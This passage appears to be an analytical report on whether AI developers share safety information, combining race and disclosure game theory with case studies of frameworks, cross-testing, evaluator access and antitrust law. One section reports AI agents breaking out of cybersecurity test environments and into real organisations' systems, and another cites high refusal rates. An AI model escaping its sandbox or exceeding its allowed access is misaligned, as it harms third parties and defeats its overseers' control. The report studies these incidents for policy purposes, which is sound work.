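A firm loses 1 by sharing alone but gains 0.8 by sharing when its rival also shares, provided that the two then settle on pacing. If both firms had discovered the same methods, the second contribution would add nothing to *g*, and neither firm would have a reason to share. Complementarity here depends on the firms having different methods to share, and on neither firm being able to make pacing possible alone.

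Faster safety progress also may not end racing. In the table of three regions, racing ended once *g* reached 0.9, but that result depends on the constant hazard, which exposes firms to the full λ as soon as they cross the threshold. If the hazard instead rises in proportion to their distance above the threshold, racers that stay close to it are in little danger, and rapid safety progress keeps them close. Fudenberg and Koh prove that racing can then remain an equilibrium however close *g* gets to 1.

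With the same α, β and *r*, suppose the hazard rises by 0.01 for each year of full-speed progress above the threshold. Pacing is not an equilibrium when *g* is 0.5 but becomes one when *g* is 0.8. Racing is also an equilibrium at 0.8, and remains one however much further *g* rises. The race does become safer, with the chance of a disaster over ten years falling from 22 percent when *g* is 0.5 to about 10 percent when it is 0.8. Shared safety methods could therefore be valuable even if nobody slowed down.

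### Do safer developers go faster?

Some of that benefit may be lost if developers respond to better safety by speeding up. Gan estimates the size of this loss in a model calibrated to a scenario from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In the model, three laboratories each choose a constant share of their computing power to devote to capability research. Faster research gives a laboratory a better chance of winning the prize but leaves less time to learn how to make powerful models safe. A catastrophe at any laboratory destroys the prize for all three.

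In the baseline, each of the three laboratories spends half its computing power on capability research. They take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe on the way. If a rule required all three to spend the same share on capability research, set to maximise their joint payoff, they would take 69 months and the chance of catastrophe would be about 6 percent. These figures come from an illustrative scenario and do not measure the real risk.

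The three laboratories together would accept another month's delay if it reduced the total hazard by at least 0.25 percentage points. A racing laboratory would accept it only if the reduction were at least 8.3 points, and competition for the prize accounts for 7.5 of those points. The thresholds differ because a laboratory bears only a third of the hazard its own speed creates but keeps all the extra chance of winning.

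If safety research became 25 percent more productive and the laboratories kept the same speed, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 63 percent. But they would raise the research share from 50 to 61 percent, because with less hazard left, waiting another month would prevent less of it. The chance of catastrophe would therefore fall only to 66 percent. For the larger improvements Gan also considers, the faster race cancels between 26 and 34 percent of the safety gain. Requiring every laboratory to devote 25 percent of its computing power to safety, instead of 5 percent, would lower the chance to 53.6 percent, even though the laboratories would put the rest into capability research.

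In Gan's model, laboratories choose one research share and keep it, so they cannot restrain one another by threatening to race later, as firms can in Fudenberg and Koh's model. This helps explain why better safety encourages speed in one model and restraint in the other. In both models, better safety makes firms less likely to suffer a disaster.

The shared hazard can also give a laboratory a selfish reason to help its rivals, even if they share nothing in return. In the example, a safety improvement that reaches all three laboratories raises the chance of avoiding catastrophe from 25 to 34 percent. Each still has a one-in-three chance of winning the prize, so its expected payoff rises by more than a third. But a laboratory might benefit more by keeping the improvement to itself and using it to go faster. The model does not include this comparison.

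This benefit can grow as others share, for the same reason that screening baggage became more worthwhile for each airline as others did it. Suppose each laboratory's shared method multiplies the chance of avoiding catastrophe by 1.2. The first method raises the chance from 25 to 30 percent, a gain of 5 points, and the second raises it from 30 to 36 percent, a gain of 6. The laboratories' decisions to share are then strategic complements, but the effect is small, and overlap between the methods could easily reverse it.

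### More competitors and more resources

Sharing may also affect how many developers stay in the race. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide their resources between speed and safety while competing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI that can do most of what people can. When the same total resources are split among more firms, the industry shifts some resources from safety to speed, and the risk of catastrophe rises. Beyond a critical number of firms, they race even though each expects the arrival of AGI to leave it worse off.

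Gan's figures also show risk rising with the number of laboratories, although each additional laboratory there brings its own computing power. The chance of catastrophe is 53 percent with two laboratories, 75 percent with three and 81 percent with four. If shared methods saved enough money to keep a fourth developer in the race, the extra 6 percentage points of risk would cancel much of the 9-point benefit of the safety improvement described above.

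Shared safety research can also act like an increase in each firm's resources, because a firm that doesn't have to repeat a rival's work can use those resources elsewhere. In the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, more resources per firm always bring AGI sooner, but their effect on the risk changes direction at the critical number of firms. If this comparison holds, the same exchange of safety research could lower or raise the risk, depending on how many firms are competing.

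### What if developers shared capability research?

Gan finds that when every laboratory publishes all its capability findings immediately, the laboratories choose the same slow pace as they would under a common rule. None can get ahead, so speed no longer improves its chance of winning. Each laboratory's research also advances all the others, so the laboratory bears the full consequences of the hazard it adds. This case is an exception, because the argument for slowing down otherwise seems to rule out sharing the methods that make models stronger.

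This result assumes that every laboratory publishes, without explaining why any would. A laboratory that kept its findings secret while its rivals published everything would have their findings as well as its own, and would take the lead. This situation is closer to the Prisoner's Dilemma of Game A than to a Stag Hunt. Gan also notes that publication delays, private research and foreign rivals would all weaken the effect.

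A leader that shares its capabilities with a lagging competitor could create a second source of risk. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a model of competition between states by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, finds that when rivalry is moderate, the state that is behind does not use a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader. Sharing only safety knowledge would avoid this problem, if it could be separated from knowledge about capabilities.

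None of these race models lets a developer choose whether to share its information. Emery-Xu and colleagues name voluntary disclosure as a subject for future work. Research on conventional arms races has included this choice. According to Emery-Xu and colleagues, Meirowitz and Sartori (2008) find that states prefer to keep their military strength secret because secrecy helps them bargain, even when it makes war more likely. A developer hoping to negotiate favourable terms for a joint slowdown might have the same motive for secrecy.

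Emery-Xu and colleagues point to Stafford and Trager (2022) on agreements in which a leader shares technology with competitors that would otherwise race. They see a precedent in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which states without nuclear weapons receive help with peaceful nuclear technology. In such a bargain, the recipient offers restraint in return, rather than information as in the exchanges in earlier sections. A lagging AI developer with few safety findings to share could still bargain with the leader by agreeing to slow down, provided that the leader could check whether it had.

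## Have AI developers' disclosures led others to disclose?

Since 2023, AI developers have published safety plans, tested one another's models, exchanged warnings about attackers, and admitted that their models broke into other organisations' systems. Often, several developers acted within weeks of one another. A cascade would produce that pattern, but so would a law, a scandal or a persistent reporter pressuring all of them at once.

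### Influence or coincidence?

The economist Charles Manski called this difficulty the reflection problem in *Identification of Endogenous Social Effects* (1993). Someone who knows nothing about mirrors and sees a person and their reflection move together cannot tell which is making the other move. Manski gives three reasons why members of a group may behave alike. Applied to companies, they may respond to one another's behaviour, they may respond to one another's characteristics, such as a rival's size, or they may be similar and face similar circumstances. Disclosure can cascade from one company to the next only if companies respond to one another's behaviour.

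Suppose a developer's chance of disclosing is *a* + *bs*, where *s* is the proportion of developers that disclose and *b* measures how strongly they influence one another. The proportion settles at *a*/(1 − *b*), which is 60 percent both when *a* is 0.6 and *b* is 0 and when *a* is 0.3 and *b* is 0.5. Counting disclosures alone can't distinguish these two industries, but a new incentive that raised *a* by 0.1 would bring disclosure to 70 percent in the industry without influence and to 80 percent in the other.

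The order of events is some evidence of influence, because a company cannot copy a disclosure that has not happened yet. But companies react to a shared event at different speeds, and the slower ones can look like followers. Seo's statistical method for separating influence from common causes needs data on many companies, but there are only about half a dozen leading AI developers. For each case we can still ask whether the later company knew of the earlier disclosure, what reason it gave at the time, and whether it did more than a law, a reporter or a shared supplier would have made it do anyway. For the chain to continue, the second company's action must then lead a third company to disclose.

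A company's stated reason deserves some doubt. For example, a company that says a rival's accident prompted its own review is also reminding customers of that accident.

### Safety frameworks

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, describing how it would test for dangerous capabilities and which safeguards it would need before going further with a model that had them. Anthropic calls it the first policy of its kind. OpenAI followed with a beta version of its *Preparedness Framework* in December 2023, and Google DeepMind with its *Frontier Safety Framework* in May 2024. A few days later, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies promised to publish such frameworks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon published theirs early that month.

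The frameworks look alike, with capability thresholds, tests and matching safeguards, so the later companies probably learned from the earlier ones. But other organizations were promoting the idea at the same time. ARC Evals, the evaluation group that later became METR, published a description of such policies in the same month that Anthropic published its policy. Before its summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, the British government asked leading developers to describe their safety policies, and it included this kind of scaling policy in its list of practices. A few days before the summit, OpenAI announced that it was working on a framework.

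The Seoul deadline explains the timing of the later policies better than any company's example does. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon published no equivalent to Anthropic's policy for well over a year after it came out, and then all three published within days of the deadline they had agreed to.

Anthropic may still have influenced them indirectly, since a government can more easily ask for something that one company has already shown to be possible. In that case, the later companies were responding to the government's request, and their own gain from publishing did not necessarily rise with each new framework. Legislation has since made it even harder to measure how much disclosure is voluntary. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* notes that California and New York law already require some of it.

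Commitments can also weaken when rivals do not match them. OpenAI revised its framework in April 2025 to say that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development when its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Both changes openly tie one company's precautions to another's, a form of strategic complementarity in which weaker precautions at one company can lead to weaker precautions at others.

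The revision that dropped Anthropic's pledge also introduced regular risk reports, so the company promised less restraint but more disclosure. The spread of frameworks is therefore better evidence that companies will publish plans than that they will follow them. Imitation probably shaped what the frameworks contain, but most of the companies adopted them because of a common deadline.

### Testing each other's models

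In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's public models, and both published their findings on 27 August. Each relaxed some of its safeguards so the other could see how the underlying models behaved. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, and OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.

Each company reported some results that did not favor its own models. OpenAI found that the Claude models refused to answer up to 70 percent of the questions in a test of whether models invent facts, while its own models answered more often and made more mistakes. Anthropic found GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 more willing than the Claude models to help with harmful requests, but judged o3 at least as well behaved as the Claude models overall.

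OpenAI and Anthropic gave each other access to products that customers could already use, not to unreleased models or training methods, and risked some embarrassment when the results came out. The arrangement kept safety testing separate from ordinary competition. Wired reported in August 2025 that Anthropic had cut off OpenAI's general access to Claude for breaking its terms of service, but would continue to allow access for safety evaluations.

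OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to swap access, so neither had to go first without knowing whether the other would reciprocate. The exercise is therefore good evidence that close rivals can cooperate, but only weak evidence about what happens when one developer discloses first. If it had started a cascade, we would expect a third developer to ask to join, or the original pair to test each other regularly. No third developer appears to have announced a similar swap, and the original pair do not appear to have published a second round.

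A practice spreads slowly through separate agreements between pairs of developers. Six developers form 15 pairs, and each pair would need its own terms and legal approval. Outside testers also find some of the same flaws. If each tester has an even chance of catching a particular flaw that the developer missed, the first tester brings the chance of catching it to 50 percent, the second adds 25 points and the third adds 12.5. A company that has already arranged one swap may therefore have less reason to arrange another.

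### An outside rival

The members of the Frontier Model Forum all signed its information-sharing agreement at the same time, in March 2025, so none could see another sign before deciding whether to follow. The exchange is also confidential, so outsiders can't tell whether one company's contributions led the others to contribute more.

In 2026 members also began using the Forum to counter distillation, which means training a model on the answers of another, usually stronger, model. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. In April, Bloomberg reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were sharing information through the Forum to detect such copying.

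Here the members compete with one another but share a rival. A company that catches a network of fake accounts and tells no one may protect its own model, but the network can still collect answers from its competitors' models, and the resulting Chinese model will compete with all the members.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that developer A has blocked such a network and that the network has a 50 percent chance of success at each of developers B and C. The chance that it succeeds at one or both is 75 percent. A warning from A would lower the chance at each to 10 percent and the overall chance to 19 percent, a drop of 56 percentage points. If A loses 5 units of value when the network makes a successful copy at one or both, and writing the warning uses up 1 unit, sharing gains A 0.56 × 5 − 1 = 1.8 units.

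Now suppose that B and C have already warned each other about similar accounts, so that the chance at each is only 30 percent. The overall chance is then 51 percent, and A's warning lowers it by 32 points instead of 56, so A gains only 0.6 from sharing. A's warning is worth less because the others share, which makes the choices strategic substitutes, but A shares in both cases. Every member could contribute in this way without waiting for another to start.

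The exchange on distillation therefore shows AI developers sharing information when each of them benefits individually. It is weak evidence about whether they would share jailbreaks or safety methods that would mostly help a direct competitor. Even for distillation, the value of the exchange depends on the outside threat. If the copied models stopped taking customers from the members, A's gain would fall below zero.

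### Models that broke into real systems

The clearest sequence of disclosures came in the summer of 2026, when four developers acknowledged that their models had broken into real organisations during cybersecurity tests.

| Developer | When the breaches happened | When the developer acknowledged them | What came just before |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | July | 21 July | Hugging Face disclosed the attack |
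| Anthropic | From April | 30 July | OpenAI's disclosure and Anthropic's own review |
| Meta | Unknown | 5 or 6 August | A report in The Information |
| Google | May | September | A press report |

OpenAI's disclosure, which began the sequence, was not entirely voluntary. OpenAI's models had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to OpenAI's later *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents on 20 July. Once Hugging Face had gone public, staying silent would have meant risking that someone else would find the source.

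Anthropic's response comes closest to meeting the test. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) states that the company began its review in response to OpenAI's disclosure. The review started on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's announcement, and Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations the same day. It searched 141,006 test runs for signs that Claude had reached the internet, and by the next day it had found six in which a model had broken into a real organisation. Three organisations had been breached, and the two that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed.

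Without OpenAI's disclosure, those organisations might never have learned what had happened. The transcripts had existed since April, but nobody had searched them for this kind of failure. The disclosure models described earlier assume that a firm already knows its bad news and decides whether to reveal it. In this case, OpenAI's disclosure gave Anthropic a reason to look and showed it what to search for, and this spillover led to a second disclosure.

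OpenAI's example may also have made Anthropic more willing to publish, but this is less certain. After finding the breaches, Anthropic had to tell the three organisations and Irregular, the contractor whose test environment the models had been using. The news could easily have leaked, which may have given Anthropic a separate reason to publish. But OpenAI's admission probably also made publication less damaging, because Anthropic could compare its own incidents with a rival's, which the first company to disclose cannot do. Anthropic praised OpenAI for publishing, then listed the ways in which its own incidents were different. For instance, OpenAI's models had used an unknown software flaw to escape, while Claude had gone through a connection left open by mistake.

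Anthropic urged other developers to carry out similar reviews. Meta and Google later acknowledged similar breaches, both after a press report. *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing*, by Mann for The Information, reported that Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 had broken into a company and changed its internal systems. Meta then confirmed the incident to Fortune (2026). The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026), a Reuters story, quotes Meta's statement that a misconfiguration by Irregular had given the model internet access. In the statement, Meta compares the incident with those at other companies but doesn't say they prompted a review. Meta would not tell NPR (2026) what else its model had done.

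Google took longer. According to a news report quoted by Willison (2026), Google's Gemini model hacked three companies in May, again in a test run by Irregular. Google confirmed this in September, well over a month after Anthropic had asked other developers to check.

Irregular is a common cause of the kind Manski warned about. It told NPR that Meta's incident was of the same nature as Anthropic's, and the report Willison quotes also connects Irregular with incidents at OpenAI. A faulty test environment can produce similar breaches at several customers, and the contractor's own investigation can then reveal them together. Anthropic told Irregular about its breaches on 27 July, and Irregular was soon running its own investigation. Meta could therefore have learned about its breach from Irregular, from its own review after reading Anthropic's post, or from a reporter's questions. If Irregular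 alerted Meta because of what Anthropic had found, Anthropic influenced Meta by privately warning a supplier rather than by publishing.

One company's disclosure could also have influenced others through reporters. Suppose a company loses 6 if it announces a breach, 10 if a reporter reveals it, and nothing if it stays secret. The company then expects to lose less by announcing if the chance of exposure is above 60 percent. Each admission raises that chance by giving reporters a reason to question other companies that use the same contractor. This makes the companies' disclosures strategic complements even if their customers never hold silence against them. But neither Meta nor Google announced its breach before the press reported it. They may have thought exposure unlikely, or may not have finished investigating. Meta was still investigating when it confirmed its breach, only about a week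 after Anthropic's post, so it might have published on its own a little later, but Google had much more time.

Officials also reacted, which could make the next company more hesitant to disclose. In a letter about Meta's incident, members of the U.S. Senate (2026) called for federal testing standards and disclosure obligations. In November, California sued OpenAI. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports the attorney general's claim that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control". A developer's lawyers might conclude that admitting one incident invites questions about all the others. The Frontier Model Forum said this fear would discourage sharing.

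So far, Anthropic has continued to disclose incidents despite the reaction. *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident* (Muncaster, 2026) reports a fourth breach, which the company disclosed in September. A company that has already admitted three breaches probably loses less by admitting another, so its first disclosure may make later ones easier for itself as well as for its rivals.

Anthropic says that OpenAI's disclosure led to its own, which followed within nine days. The evidence that these disclosures then led Meta or Google to disclose is much weaker, because the contractor and the press could explain both companies' disclosures.

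### The promise to admit outside evaluators

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive publicly committed the company to giving a team of outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*). The evaluators would check whether Anthropic followed its own safety practices, report incidents, and examine both its finished models and how it trained them. Amodei said Anthropic would do this alone, and called on governments to require other leading developers to match it.

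In the extension of Fudenberg and Koh's model discussed earlier, a developer gains nothing by revealing its progress alone, so Anthropic's decision to go first suggests it expected some other benefit. Amodei presents the commitment as part of an effort to make companies compete on safety. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* mentions a more cynical interpretation, that the essay was marketing before Anthropic sold shares to the public.

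Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied the same day that OpenAI would also adopt independent evaluators with employee-level access, according to Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*. Elon Musk, who leads xAI, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind expressed support but made no such promise. Musk wrote only that "Dario is right".

Altman responded so quickly, and in such similar terms, that coincidence is unlikely. But The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he also said pacing had been a main topic of discussion at OpenAI in recent weeks. The Hugging Face attack had also given both companies a reason to consider outside scrutiny. Amodei's essay probably determined the timing and content of OpenAI's promise, even if OpenAI was already considering something similar.

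On 29 September, the large American developers signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that included a pledge to work with an independent outside auditor or evaluator. This added a second common cause. From then on, a company could bring in an evaluator because of Anthropic, the Accord, or both. The difference between the two standards is still some evidence of the cause, since the Accord asked for some kind of outside assessment, while Altman had promised employee-level access.

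Anthropic announced its arrangements with METR on 15 October. *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) mentions both Amodei's pledge and the Accord. On 16 November, OpenAI announced a programme with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The table compares Anthropic's arrangement with OpenAI's best-documented one.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
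|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people for four months |
| Access | About the same as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, without customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | Selected models, training records and monitoring systems needed for four questions |
| Publication | Anthropic can't veto findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR may publicly question | OpenAI can request redactions, though not because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo may explain their effect |

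The details of METR's access come from Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, and the details about Apollo's team come from Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo's publication terms, which also bar Apollo from publishing what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently.

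OpenAI's other arrangements are also limited. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's internal alignment tests. Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's own researchers. METR will study misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results.

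Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) cites several researchers who thought this fell well short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety group Nightingale, said that only two of the assessors seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal messages. If an employee OpenAI has not approved contacts Apollo, the assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that no standards for such work exist yet and it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

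Mowshowitz welcomes the programme but concludes that it does not meet Altman's pledge, and he notes that OpenAI's announcement cites the Accord but not the pledge. The programme exceeds the Accord's requirement in some ways, since OpenAI gave outsiders access to unreleased models and source code. Anthropic's example may partly explain this. The programme's restrictions suggest that it was much easier to copy a public promise than to provide the access it described.

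Reuters reported in October that both companies had sought significant power over what evaluators could publish, and that Anthropic had recently become more flexible. Anthropic's other evaluators have weaker rights than METR. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that Accenture, which Anthropic named as its first embedded evaluator and pays directly, is also its business partner.

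OpenAI's relations with outsiders became tense before its programme began. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that OpenAI dismissed three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with evaluators, which OpenAI disputed.

METR works at both companies, so it could help good terms spread. Before accepting an assignment at one developer, it can ask for rights that another has already granted. On 14 October it proposed that developers allow private staff interviews, quick publication, and openness about limits on access. Evaluators have less bargaining power when a developer can choose a less demanding evaluator.

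By December the government was setting a common timetable for the companies. Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026. As with the Seoul deadline, if a company meets this one, that will be little evidence that a competitor persuaded it.

### Competing for recruits

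Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, suggests why companies might match each other's practices without government involvement. He writes that many people joined Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. He says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice, and that customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect.

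Competition for recruits affects companies' payoffs, but it need not make their choices complementary. Suppose 100 people who care about outside evaluators are choosing between two developers. They divide equally if both companies have evaluators or neither does, and 70 choose the only company that has them. The first developer to adopt evaluators goes from 50 recruits to 70, and a rival that then does the same goes from 30 to 50. Each gains 20, so both companies will adopt evaluators without waiting for each other if 20 more recruits justify it, and neither will otherwise.

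The choices become complements if the first company changes what recruits expect. Before September 2026, few applicants would have asked whether METR had a desk in the office. If many began to ask after Anthropic's announcement, going first would have brought in perhaps 5 recruits, while a rival that didn't match it would now lose 20. Losing key researchers may also hurt a company more than gaining the same number helps it.

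Amodei is describing his own company's strategy from experience, and he doesn't name the practices or the companies that copied them. His account would be more convincing if the developers that lost the most recruits to Anthropic were also the first to match its practices. OpenAI's promise fits his account, but the Hugging Face attack could also explain it.

The evaluator case is therefore good evidence that one company's promise led to another's, but much weaker evidence that the practice spread that way.

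### What the transparency scores add

These cases attracted attention because companies disclosed something. A regular survey of what companies publish also records what they leave out. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which Bommasani, Klyman, Longpre and colleagues introduced in 2023, scores developers on 100 yes-or-no indicators, covering topics such as training data, computing power, tests for risk and how people use the models.

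| Edition | Developers | Average score | Highest score | Main source of information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 | 54 | The researchers' own search of public documents |
| May 2024 | 14 | 58 | 85 | Reports from the developers |
| December 2025 | 13 | 40 | 95 | Reports from developers, or the researchers' search when a developer sent none |

Most of the 21-point rise in the average score between the first two editions came after the researchers asked each developer, in 2024, to submit a report answering the same questions. On average, these reports made public new information on 16.6 indicators. Without it, the average score would have been about 41, only 4 points above the 2023 figure. The rise is therefore weak evidence of a cascade. Developers may have answered partly because they expected rivals to answer, but the averages can't show that.

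The fall to 40 is just as difficult to interpret, because the 2025 edition included different companies and revised indicators, some of which were more demanding. Still, it is hard to reconcile with a cascade strong enough to raise disclosure across the industry. Scores ranged from 12 to 54 in 2023, and from 14 (xAI and Midjourney) to 95 (IBM) in 2025. The top score therefore rose by 41 points and the bottom score by only 2.

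Meta published its safety framework in February 2025, as it had promised in Seoul, but its transparency score fell from 60 in 2024 to 31 in 2025. Even allowing for the harder questions in 2025, Meta was not becoming more open in every area. A safety framework describes how a company plans to handle future risks and can reveal very little about its current models. Information about training data is more useful to competitors, and to people who might sue, than a framework is.

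The index also leaves out private exchanges, so the Frontier Model Forum could have become more active while the scores fell. All three editions came out before the breaches and evaluator agreements of 2026. A later edition could show whether the companies that gave evaluators access also began to publish more, if the researchers repeat enough of the same questions.

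## What could start sharing that does not start by itself?

Government deadlines explain much of what AI developers have disclosed so far, but sharing can start in other ways. A developer may withhold information because it fears going first, because it can use its rivals' information without giving any back, or because its lawyers object, and each of these obstacles needs a different remedy.

### Promises that take effect together

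In the chain of five firms described earlier, sharing stopped at firm 1 once firm 2 became slightly more reluctant, although all five would have kept sharing if they had all begun. Conditional commitments, which bind a firm only if enough others join, could get all five to begin. As before, a firm gains 2*m* − *k* by sharing when *m* others share.

| Firm | *k* | Other sharers it needs | Gain if all five share |
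|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | 0 | 9 |
| 2 | 2.5 | 2 | 5.5 |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| 4 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| 5 | 7 | 4 | 1 |

Suppose each firm signs a promise to share if its requirement is met, and sends it to a trusted body. The body starts with all five firms and removes any whose requirement the others don't meet. Here it removes nobody, so all five promises take effect at once. This procedure finds the highest equilibrium, while firms that move one at a time reach only the lowest. Signing is safe because a promise never binds a firm that would do better by withholding. If firm 5 refused to sign, the other four would still share.

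Conditional promises are weaker against free-riding. In the earlier game, where a firm gains 2 from every other firm that shares and loses 3 by sharing, a firm does better by not sharing, however many others share. A promise can still work if it requires all five firms, because a firm that refuses then gets 0 instead of 5. But if four are enough, one firm can stay out and get 8 while the four signatories get 3 each, so every firm would prefer to be the one outside. Someone also has to enforce the promise, because a signatory would gain 3 by breaking it, whereas in the chain of five no firm would want to break it.

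The condition must also be something outsiders can check. OpenAI's charter, which Felstead quotes, promises to stop competing with a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" and start helping it if it comes close to building artificial general intelligence first. If a rival claimed to meet that condition, OpenAI could dispute almost every word of it.

*Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) applies the same idea to the information itself. The players are computer programs that can read one another's code, so each can make its actions depend on the other's commitments. Earlier research showed that such programs can cooperate even in a Prisoner's Dilemma, but assumed they had no private information. DiGiovanni and Clifton let a program reveal its private information only if the other program's commitments are acceptable. They prove that, under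 certain conditions, the players can then do as well without a mediator as if they had pooled everything they knew.

For example, suppose a developer has a report on how its agents escaped from a test. It gains 3 if a rival uses the report to fix its own systems and sends a similar one back, but loses 5 if the rival shows the report to customers instead. Without commitments, the developer should send the report only if it is more than 62.5 percent sure that the rival will fix its systems and reciprocate. If the rival must first commit to doing both, the developer no longer has to guess.

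Two programs that each wait for the other's decision could wait forever. DiGiovanni and Clifton avoid this by having each program occasionally act without checking the other. Companies can't read one another's plans the way programs can read code, but an independent body could hold two companies' reports, confirm that neither is empty, and release them together. A court, or the threat of losing access, would still have to enforce the companies' promise not to misuse the reports.

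### Starting with a small group

When firms can't make binding promises, they may be able to build trust by starting small. Roberto Weber tested this in *Managing Growth to Achieve Efficient Coordination in Large Groups* (2006), using the minimum-effort game described earlier. Groups that began with 12 people fell to low effort, as in the Texas experiments. Weber started other groups with two people and gradually grew them to 12. Some of these groups kept their effort well above the minimum at full size. Their success depended on newcomers knowing how the group had behaved before they joined.

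A calculation with the payoffs from the Texas experiments suggests why. In a new group of 12, a player needs to be about 94 percent sure that each of the other 11 will choose the highest effort. If the player is already 99 percent sure of ten of them, being about 55 percent sure of the eleventh is enough.

The 2025 tests in which OpenAI and Anthropic examined each other's models could have started such a group, with a third developer joining after a few successful rounds. Growing this way is harder for a confidential exchange, because applicants can't see whether the members keep their promises. The exchange could show applicants how many warnings each member had sent and how quickly others had replied, without revealing the warnings.

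### Making contribution the price of access

A rule that only contributors receive information removes the reward for free-riding immediately, whereas the threat of later exclusion works only on firms that care enough about the future. In the game with a benefit of 2 and a cost of 3, the rule changes the payoffs to these:

| Other contributors | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payoff if the firm contributes | −3 | −1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
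| Payoff if it doesn't | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Without the rule, the gain from sharing was −3 in every column. With the rule, it rises as more firms share, so the choices are strategic complements and the game is a Stag Hunt. If three firms start sharing together, each earns 1, and the other two then gain by joining. The three firms are a critical coalition, and they could use a conditional promise to start sharing.

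But a firm might meet the rule with a worthless report. Suppose writing one lowers the firm's payoff by 0.5, and a reviewer spots it with probability α and denies the firm access for that round. With four other honest contributors, a firm does best to be honest if α is at least 0.31. With only two, α must be at least 0.63, because a firm that is caught loses access to fewer honest reports. Founders of an exchange therefore most need careful outside verification when the exchange is smallest. Evaluators who work inside a company are better placed to provide it than rivals, since they may see incidents that the company left out of its report.

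Members-only access can also harm the public. A jailbreak that works on members' models may also work on an outside developer's model, and that developer's users suffer if nobody warns it. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* notes that the Frontier Model Forum includes neither startups nor Elon Musk's SpaceXAI. An exchange could send urgent warnings to everyone and keep its tests and detailed analysis for contributors, but the free warnings would then give no one a reason to contribute.

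### What US antitrust law allows

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat some agreements, such as price-fixing, as illegal whatever their purpose, but they usually judge information exchanges under the "rule of reason", which weighs harm to competition against benefits to it. In *United States v. Container Corporation of America* (1969), the Supreme Court found an exchange of price information among cardboard-box makers illegal because it tended to stabilise prices.

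Sharing a jailbreak is probably lawful because it contains no information about prices. A joint decision to delay a model is riskier because it could count as an agreement to limit output. Just Security notes that public safety arguments are a weak defence of such restraints, even under the rule of reason. A company that publishes an incident report on its own has made no agreement with anyone, so antitrust law mainly hinders sharing and coordination, not public disclosure.

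Uncertainty about antitrust law can prevent even lawful sharing. In late 2024, the two federal antitrust agencies, the Department of Justice (DOJ) and the Federal Trade Commission, withdrew their guidelines on collaboration between competitors. A company can ask the agencies for an opinion on a specific plan, but an answer often takes months. According to Just Security, the Frontier Model Forum's director, Chris Meserole, testified that members had to be cautious even in discussing how to detect distillation and had not discussed how to counter it. If so, the exchange on distillation described in the last section may have been narrower than it sounded.

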